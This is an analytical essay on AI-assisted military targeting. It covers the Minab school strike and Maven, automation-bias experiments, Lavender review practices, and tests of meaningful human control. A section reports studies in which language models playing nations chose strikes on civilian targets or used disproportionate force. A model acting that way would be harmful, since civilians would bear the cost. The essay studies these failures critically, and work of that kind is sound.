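The Pentagon was cutting the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths while it expanded its use of Maven. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, had reduced its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders cut such staff across the department by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter strongly hostile to the administration.

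If the team of ten had tried to review all 1,000 of the first day's targets in one eight-hour shift, they would have had less than five minutes for each target. One person working alone would have had 29 seconds. Nobody would organise the work that way, because planners prepare many targets in advance and a sensible reviewer would start with those closest to homes, schools and hospitals. Ten people could have reviewed a useful selection of those targets, but one person could have reviewed very few.

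The cuts may also affect the records that researchers need later. In a report to Congress made public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) ranks this among the largest officially recognised tolls in recent history. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the military had still not accounted for dozens of other victims from 2025.

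### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

Many people immediately suspected that AI had chosen the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify it as a target, according to Air Force Times, and military investigators looked into the same possibility. Later evidence points mainly to an old mistake in a database.

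The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Just Security noted that the same block contained buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which were lawful targets. By 2017 builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The American databases continued to list the compound as a military site.

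One analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets. The New York Times suggests that nobody else fixed the entry because the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

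There were later chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that there had been repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the attack. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports their view that skipping this step directly contributed to the strike. American doctrine treats vetting the intelligence behind a target as optional, according to The Decoder, but a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it.

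The sources disagree most about the software. Semafor's sources blamed people, saying that reviewers who had only outdated information and did not compare new satellite images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, the staff cuts and too much reliance on AI were to blame. Under time pressure, staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes. Some at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the Minab entry, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

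These accounts are compatible. Bloomberg's officials describe a check that staff assumed the software was doing, and Semafor's sources describe a check that people should have done. None of the accounts says that an algorithm classified a school as a naval base. Erfan's headline, which says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, presents one of three contributing failures as the whole explanation.

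Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that users wanted such a check and that Palantir could supply it, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since nobody has shown that the company had promised one.

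If the analyst's note from 2019 had reached the main database, the school would probably not have been on the list, however quickly staff worked. Without Maven, planners working by hand would have started from the same wrong entry, but they would have produced fewer targets in the time available and might have looked at each for longer. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

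The disaster very probably would not have happened without the outdated entry. The software plausibly contributed too, but this is harder to establish because it depends on what people would have done with more time, and they had left the entry uncorrected for years when they had plenty of time.

A civilian-casualty limit would probably have made no difference at Minab, because planners who believed the building belonged to a naval base would have counted the people inside as military. Even a limit of zero did not prevent the deaths at Hatra in 2015. The Pentagon had abolished its cutoff values in 2018, and Erfan's summary mentions no such limit for Iran.

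The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own explanation of the Minab school strike. According to Egypt Independent, investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the attack. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike broke the law of war and, in a second part, American accountability.

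## How well people check machine recommendations

Before the Minab school strike, some staff had counted on Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Psychologists would call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Minab seems closer to an error of omission.

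Most experiments test only whether people follow wrong advice. No published experiment seems to have had trained analysts review real target files, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of officer cadets, members of the public and doctors.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they played ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, after the cadets answered, an AI program or a human analyst recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change theirs. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares their results with those of 702 young, university-educated civilians who did the same task in 2022.

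When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in about 8 per cent of rounds and the civilians in about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The result is encouraging for armies, but the cadets made only 20 such errors between them, so the estimate is rough. The researchers also counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could have found the right answer by looking at the picture. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the features, so nobody could verify the advice.

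The cadets were better at the task to begin with. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has little reason to turn down advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, and the researchers think West Point's training may explain the rest. But West Point selects its students, so the comparison can't separate what the cadets learned there from what they were like when they arrived.

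Both groups ignored good advice from the AI far more often than they followed bad advice, although the measure counts everyone who kept a first answer, whatever their reason. Either mistake can cause deaths. According to the same researchers, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down. In 2003, faulty identification by Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

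The civilians came from a much larger experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include switches to correct advice, so they measure reliance, not error. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a short introductory course on AI would make an officer more careful.

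### Deferring to a machine that guesses

People deferred much more in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put participants through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to choose from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it had warned participants when it introduced itself that it could be wrong.

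| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed the decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's human appearance made little difference. Online, people still changed their identifications in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box.

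There were only two possible answers, so whenever the robot contradicted a correct participant, it was wrong. Participants in the laboratory were right 72 per cent of the time at first, so they would have done better to keep their first answers whenever the robot disagreed. They couldn't know this, because nobody told them how accurate they or the robot were. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Switching would have been sensible if those ratings had been accurate, but participants were wrong to credit the robot with competence it had never shown. They were also less willing to reverse a judgement that the people in the image were civilians, which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

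An army gives its analysts better grounds for trust than this, though not always good enough ones. The cadets at West Point switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Relying on such a label is reasonable if the label is true, but the 90 per cent figure for Lavender, for instance, no longer applied once officers lowered the suspicion cut-off.

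Expertise gives some protection against wrong machine recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so even they got more than half of these cases wrong.

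*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern in the diagnosis of ear infections. Made-up AI advice misled medical students most, but on balance it did not mislead physicians with 11 or more years of experience.

Deference to machine recommendations may also fade over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson which found that Kentucky judges at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, but later drifted back toward their old habits. Experiments that last 12 minutes can't show whether deference fades or grows over longer periods.

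### Rare errors and short deadlines

Reviewers can also miss a machine's mistakes because they are rare, even if they don't trust the machine much. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. Similarly, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Users may therefore catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes when it is more accurate.

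This could apply to Lavender even though one wrong name in ten is not rare, because reviewers' vigilance presumably depends on the errors they notice. Suppose one in ten of the wrong names belongs to a woman, and an officer checks only whether the target is male. He will notice one error in every hundred names. If no post-strike assessment tells him about the other nine, he may conclude in good faith that the list is 99 per cent accurate.

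Time pressure lowers accuracy even without a machine. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73 per cent of test questions correctly without a time limit and 50 per cent with one. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure worked faster when they saw the AI's answer first, but relied on it too much. It did not find this trade-off among people without a deadline.

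It is hard to say how large an effect a deadline would have in targeting. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder aircraft rounds, but those rounds gave people less time and also hid the features better.

Participants in the drone simulation could look at the returning image for as long as they wanted before they chose. More time would not have helped them, because the symbol was gone and they could not tell from the image whether the robot was right.

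### A reviewer with nothing else to go on

The same difficulty arises when an analyst reviews a name using only the data that put it on the list. Suppose the software lists a man because his pattern of calls resembles a fighter's. The analyst will see that same pattern in the file whether the man is a fighter or a civilian with similar habits, so an hour of review is little more useful than 20 seconds.

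Take a list of 100 names, of whom 90 are fighters and 10 are civilians. Let f be the share of the fighters whom the reviewer accepts as targets, and c the share of the civilians. Then:

share of accepted names that are right = 0.9f ÷ (0.9f + 0.1c)

If the reviewer can't tell fighters from civilians, f and c are equal and the result is 0.9, however many names he rejects. The figures for the last reviewer in the table are invented.

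| Reviewer | Fighters accepted | Civilians accepted | Accepted names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Rejects 30% after rereading the machine's evidence | 63 | 7 | 90% |
| Rejects women only | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Has separate evidence on each person | 81 | 2 | 98% |

The second reviewer is strict and may feel conscientious. He has shortened the list, so fewer civilians will die through misidentification, but each name he approves is as likely to be wrong as before. The third reviewer has some evidence of his own, a voice on the phone, but it helps him tell very few civilians from fighters.

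An analyst who rereads the machine's evidence can catch some mistakes. He may notice that the software has merged two people with the same name, or that a call came from a phone the suspect had already sold. He finds such mistakes by using knowledge the software didn't use, even if it is only common sense about how people lent and sold phones in Gaza.

A good check requires separate evidence, but the radiologists had it and many still followed wrong suggestions. For its identity check to work, an army has to give analysts another source, such as a recorded conversation or an informant's report, and make sure they assess it themselves. Providing that source takes intelligence work on every name, and making sure analysts assess it may take more time than commanders want to allow.

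### What might make the check better

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer probably helps only when they have solid grounds for their first judgement. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But the participants in their own drone simulation, like the people who identified aircraft, had already committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, and most of those in the simulation gave theirs up as soon as the robot disagreed.

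It is also awkward to apply to a target list, because a name's presence on the list already reveals the machine's answer. An army could avoid this by mixing files on listed men with files on men the software had not selected, and hiding the scores. If half the files were decoys, analysts would have twice as many to read.

Asking people for a judgement after they see a machine's advice may do harm. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, showed 192 people, including 43 students at a graduate school for military officers, images that a simulated AI had labelled. Half the design required participants to agree or disagree with each label, and the other half only to acknowledge it. Those who had to agree or disagree were then more willing to hand such decisions to the AI, although its labels were right only 48 per cent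 of the time. The experiment did not measure mistakes, but it suggests that a box marked "confirm" could make an officer more comfortable with the machine without making him more careful.

Showing how certain the system is takes hardly any time. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of clinical research, describes an experiment in which this improved doctors' diagnoses overall but worsened them when the system displayed high certainty. This is a serious drawback for a target list, because the names at the top all have high scores. The scores would also have to be accurate, so that about 95 in 100 people with a score of 95 really are fighters.

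Supervisors could plant known errors in the queue and see who catches them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong, and adds that reviewers whose managers measure them by throughput must be able to overrule the system without damaging their careers. The advice is sensible, but nobody appears to have tested planted errors in the review of targets. Including two false files among 40 each day would add about 5 per cent to an officer's work and give his supervisor 20 results after ten days. The test is limited because an officer can catch a planted error only if his sources could reveal it. If he checks only for a male voice, he could catch a planted file on a woman, so missing it would suggest that he wasn't paying attention. He couldn't catch a planted file on the intended target's brother however carefully he listened, which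 would show that the check itself is inadequate.

According to the same work, human approval of each decision degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. A limit on daily caseload would address fatigue and haste directly, but it would also slow approvals the most. An officer who checks 40 names a day would check a fifth as many under a limit of eight. There are no trials of such limits either, so the right number is unknown, and a limit would achieve little if officers spent the extra time on the same evidence.

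Taking the software away would not immediately restore independent judgement. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it, apparently because they had learned its way of sorting cases.

### From the laboratory to a 20-second check

The West Point cadets, who did best, had at most 10 seconds, less than the 20 seconds or so that the Israeli officer described spending on a name. They resisted most of the wrong advice because the picture contained the answer. Twenty seconds is enough to compare three features of an aircraft or tell whether a voice is male, but not to find out whether a man belongs to an armed group. Probably none of the participants in these experiments could have done that either.

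*What is Human in Judgment?* says in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably incorrect, citing the longer vetting times in the Washington Post's investigation. The check could still be weak if the analyst spent that time on the machine's own evidence.

Trained analysts have some advantages over the people in the experiments. They know the language and the region, may have years of experience, and have more reason to be careful because the deaths are real. Many can also ask for more information, which participants in the drone simulation could not do.

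Other differences make it harder for people reviewing strike targets to check recommendations well. They work long shifts for weeks, sometimes while angry or grieving, and in Gaza some had superiors who wanted a certain number of targets each day. Without post-strike assessments, they also seldom learned that they had been wrong, whereas a radiologist may eventually hear how a patient fared.

The experiments also differ from the Lavender case because participants were instructed to get the answer right, and the researchers recorded how often the machine's advice led them to a wrong one. Officers with general approval to use Lavender's lists could pass on a wrong name without automation bias, because their orders no longer required them to examine the intelligence behind it. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes this distinction in general terms, placing the fault with senior commanders rather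 than the operator's psychology when procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

It would therefore be wrong to multiply the length of a target list by the 67 per cent from the drone simulation or the 8 per cent from West Point. But the experiments do make it hard to believe that a check is reliable merely because a human does it. An army should have to show that its analysts catch errors, which it could do fairly cheaply by testing them with planted files.

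### Advice on how many deaths to accept

A reviewer of a target file must also decide whether the expected civilian deaths are acceptable, which has no right answer that an image could show. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice changes people's answers to this kind of question. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-centre simulation, 41 with a robot adviser and the rest with a human one. They then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from saving all the civilians and losing 6 million soldiers to saving all the soldiers and losing 4 million civilians.

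Thirty of the 62 changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive, at 49 and 48 per cent.

About half the cadets changed their minds about millions of lives after receiving advice that changed the emphasis but added no new facts. They may partly have been responding to being asked again, since the experiment had no group that chose repeatedly without advice. The scenario also differs greatly from a decision about whether to strike one house. But if a recommendation can shift a cadet's view of acceptable deaths this easily, an officer who sees a file marked as within the casualty threshold may well treat that mark as advice too.

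Language models could soon supply such advice, and researchers have begun to measure how much civilian harm the models themselves accept. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which models played six rival nations over 14 turns. The models picked from 30 actions, half of which were strikes. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of simulated deaths, based on three historical attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital. A model's score is the average over the strikes it chose:

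mean simulated deaths = sum of the values of those strikes ÷ number of those strikes

A model that hit one bridge and one railway station would score 17.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 averaged 17.6 and Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 28.4. The average across all models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Llama attacked at least one purely civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, and Gemini in one-sixth.

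These scores resemble casualty thresholds, but they reflect which targets a model chose when acting as a nation at war, not limits it applied. Advising a commander is a different task. Strikes on military targets are assigned no value and are left out of the average, so a model that attacked 40 airbases and one bridge would score 5. Drinkall also acknowledges that a menu with so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and there is no human comparison group. The differences between models and the rise over time are more informative than the scores themselves.

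In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92 per cent of the situations that tested compliance. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31 per cent, and in only 7.5 per cent after the researchers compressed it further. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, more than any other type. Three of the nine models also served as judges, although they used checklists written by military lawyers.

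The larger models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a scenario had several competing aims. A tired reviewer would be more likely to catch a recommendation to bomb a hospital than a slightly excessive estimate of an attack's value. As the models improve, the remaining errors will probably be subtle ones.

### What soldiers and the public accept

Surveys of serving officers on this subject are scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that Paul Lushenko surveyed US military personnel and cadets and found that some trust AI in theory but are conservative about how the military should use and oversee it. The West Point cadets had similar attitudes. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. These answers are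 only partly reassuring, because an officer with cautious views can still approve a long list quickly when his orders allow it.

There is better evidence about the public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, in January 2026. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set, the AI supported a human decision in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another, and acted alone in the third. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country.

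The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is generally beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. They may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own side needs to have it.

Lavender and Maven both count as lethal decision support, because a person formally approves each strike. The public is most uneasy about machines that kill without that approval. An army can therefore avoid the use people like least by having an officer approve each strike. The survey's categories don't distinguish an officer who investigates each name from one who only listens for a male voice.

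## Whether this counts as meaningful human control

Armies that use target-recommending software stress that a person approves every strike. Critics often answer that this approval falls short of "meaningful human control". Campaigners introduced that phrase in 2013 for weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, so it applies awkwardly to strikes that an officer has approved.

### A phrase meant for autonomous weapons

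Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harmful weapons, called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) went further and proposed that international law require meaningful human control over every individual attack.

The paper responded to British policy. Ministers had told parliament that people would always control weapons, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire using its own sensors. Article 36 objected that somebody always sets some limits on a robot's mission, and that these limits alone are not enough control. It wanted the operator and the planners to have information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why the system had suggested each target. A person would also have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assessed the information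 and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, described someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information. The memo also discussed shells that search an area for engine heat and may therefore hit a tractor or a school bus. One question it raised was whether an army may use a weapon that it knows will misidentify a certain percentage of objects or people. Officers who worked from Lavender's lists faced much the same question, though the lists relied on phone habits rather than engine heat.

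The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over fully autonomous weapons, which *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2016) described as weapons that would select and engage targets without such control. In the Gaza accounts, an officer ordered the strike and a crew dropped ordinary bombs, so any loss of control would have happened in an office before the aircraft took off.

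Whether this counts as meaningful human control depends partly on what people are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that many people had shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". The shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Israeli crews controlled their weapons, and the dispute is about control over the attacks.

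Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that recommendation software can let people offload the decision about who dies, even when that decision formally rests with them. They think autonomous weapons are less likely to cause this problem, although those weapons bring other risks.

### No agreed definition from Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In 2018, delegations noted that an operator needs enough reliable information to make "conscious decisions" (quoted in Devitt, 2021, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). They added that the idea of meaningful human control needed more work.

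In November 2026 the members met in Geneva for a review conference, where a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan failed. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold reports that the United States had also gradually weakened the text.

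The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. Any one of them can block a binding result. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

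Even a stronger mandate might not have covered software like Lavender, because the proposed protocol was about autonomous weapons. But Løvold quotes the head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, who mentioned "AI in the targeting cycle" in her reaction, so campaigners see a connection. No treaty yet defines meaningful human control, so an army can fail every test of it without breaking any rule that uses the phrase. It may still break the older rules on verifying targets and on proportionality.

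### What the tests ask for

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the most developed test. It starts from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone with a severe phobia, for example, may see a good reason to leave the house and still be unable to go. His mind causes what he does, but it doesn't respond properly to reasons. The paper applies this idea to a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

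They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. To find out whether it does, one asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For a man on a target list, that means:

- if he were a civilian, the system would not treat him as a target;
- if he were a fighter, it would.

A system can give many right answers and still fail. The authors describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Lavender may have had a similar fault if it gave displaced civilians higher scores because they had moved. The authors don't demand perfect reliability, and accept that someone has to decide how much is enough for a given purpose.

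The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and the same person must be able to understand that others may hold them responsible. They need not be present at the end, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to drink. The condition fails if the programmers know the software's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software.

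The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a more practical approach. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), its 2021 position is that people must supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people.

The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level. Kerstin Vignard, a UN disarmament researcher quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, preferred "control" because she thought "judgment" was more passive.

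### Three ways to approve the same list

Suppose an army has a software-generated list of 37,000 names and can approve strikes in one of three ways. In the first, analysts investigate each man using evidence that did not come from the software, and a commander weighs his importance against the expected civilian deaths. In the second, an officer spends 20 seconds checking that the target is male, and the strike can go ahead if expected civilian deaths are within a preset limit. In the third, nobody checks every name. Staff regularly investigate a random sample of the list, and officers approve any strike within the limit as long as the sample looks good enough.

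In all three, a person formally orders each strike. The Red Cross and US standards cover weapons, so the table applies them by analogy.

| Test | Individual investigation | Threshold and 20-second check | Threshold and sampled audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes | Fails on information | Fails on information |
| Tracking, by the reasons the law requires | Passes if the evidence is good | Fails on identity and on the target's value | Fails on both, but detects a worsening list |
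| Tracing | Passes | Doubtful | Can pass |
| Red Cross | Passes | Fails on effective supervision | Fails on effective supervision |
| US directive | Passes | Passes as a design rule | Passes as a design rule |

Investigating each target individually counts as meaningful human control only if the army does it well. A commander who relies on a badly wrong estimate of who is at home can't take into account the people who are actually there.

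The 20-second check meets Article 36's demand for a positive action, because somebody orders the strike. It doesn't meet the demand for information, because the officer doesn't examine why the software chose this man. Article 36 (2015) later told British politicians more bluntly that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

On tracking, the check responds to only one relevant fact, the target's sex, so it cannot distinguish a fighter from the brother who now uses his phone. The threshold responds to the number of expected deaths but not to the target's value.

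The audit can detect a rise in the error rate, but it misses most individual errors. If a tenth of the 37,000 names are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about 30 of the 3,700 errors. The other 3,670 stay on the list, and an innocent man has less than a 1 per cent chance that anyone will look at his file. If someone lowers the suspicion cut-off and the error rate rises to 30 per cent, the next sample will contain about 90 wrong names, and the auditors will notice a change that an officer listening for male voices would miss.

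The audit can therefore meet the tracing condition better than the quick check. A commander who reads a new error rate every week knows roughly how many of his strikes will be aimed at the wrong people, and accepts responsibility for them when he approves them. That is grim, but the tracing condition requires only that he understand this and take responsibility for it. The arrangement reported from Gaza combined the quick check with one early sample, so a commander could have kept believing the 90 per cent figure after it had stopped being true.

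The tracing condition covers people who are in a position to understand a system's limits as well as those who do understand them. In the Israeli chain, a source who had worked with Lavender's training team knew that the training data included people he did not regard as fighters. It is unclear whether the commanders who gave the general approval knew this. It is harder for them to claim ignorance about the estimates of who was at home, at least from November 2023, when American officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the estimates were badly wrong.

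The Red Cross standard requires a real chance to intervene. In Gaza there was often time to intervene, since hours could pass between the assessment and the bombing. But there was no fresh check of the house that might have given someone a reason to call off the strike. A sampled audit would not provide this check either.

The US directive is the easiest to satisfy because it concerns design. The 20-second checks resulted from orders and habits, not from the software or the aircraft, and some Israeli units listened until they heard a man talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. One could also read "appropriate levels" as a requirement on practice, but compliance would then depend on what counts as appropriate, which the directive doesn't settle.

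Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. The table uses the reasons the law requires: whether the man is a fighter, and whether killing him justifies the other deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can serve bad ends while under meaningful human control. They imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law and gets the military advantage she wanted. They say this case meets both of their conditions, because the weapon responds to her reasons and she is plainly culpable.

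If Israeli commanders wanted to bomb as many suspected members of Hamas as possible and knowingly accepted that a tenth of the names would be wrong, the system may have done what they intended and so been under their control. Critics who say that the army lost control to a machine may be making a milder accusation than they mean to.

### The case for control in advance

Commanders can exercise control before an attack by setting the rules for it, as armies have long done. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether to shoot, but he is guided by rules of engagement that others had weeks to write. People still consider his general to be in control, even though the general is elsewhere.

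Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by Roorda, who holds that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with no operator at the moment of attack, as long as commanders have followed NATO's targeting procedures. Roorda reasons that commanders control the weapon if they send it only where it will behave as they intend, and that responsibility clearly traces back to them if they send it anywhere else. Other scholars, including Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

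The two philosophers agree with Roorda that control doesn't require closeness in time or space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a complicated system without providing the training he needs to do so.

Devitt gives the most detailed account of what good advance control might look like. She models it on the advance care directive, a document in which patients list the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would similarly write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system that will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise it directly.

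The commander would first work through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers, slowing fast events enough for people to follow. The directive would then describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also assign responsibilities and list the records the system must keep for later review. Devitt's uncontroversial examples are robots that look for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and defences against cyberattacks. She argues only that a justified weapon ought to have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

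A decision that calm people make in advance with good information may be better than one that a tired officer makes seconds before a strike. This is a serious objection to the view that control has to happen in those last few seconds.

But the Israeli order of 7 October 2023 looks little like Devitt's directive. The leadership issued it within hours of the attack, with no time for the rehearsal she describes. The order set a few conditions besides the limit of 20, but the army did not carry out post-strike assessments for junior suspects, so it lacked the most important record for reviewing the rule.

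Devitt also says that a directive, like a patient's, loses its validity if the person who wrote it had misleading or partial information. A general who approved the use of Lavender's lists because of the 90 per cent figure, without learning that the figure held for only one cut-off, would be like a patient whose doctor didn't mention the side effects.

Her reason for deciding in advance also mostly does not apply here, because people have time to think when the target is a junior suspect asleep at home rather than an incoming missile.

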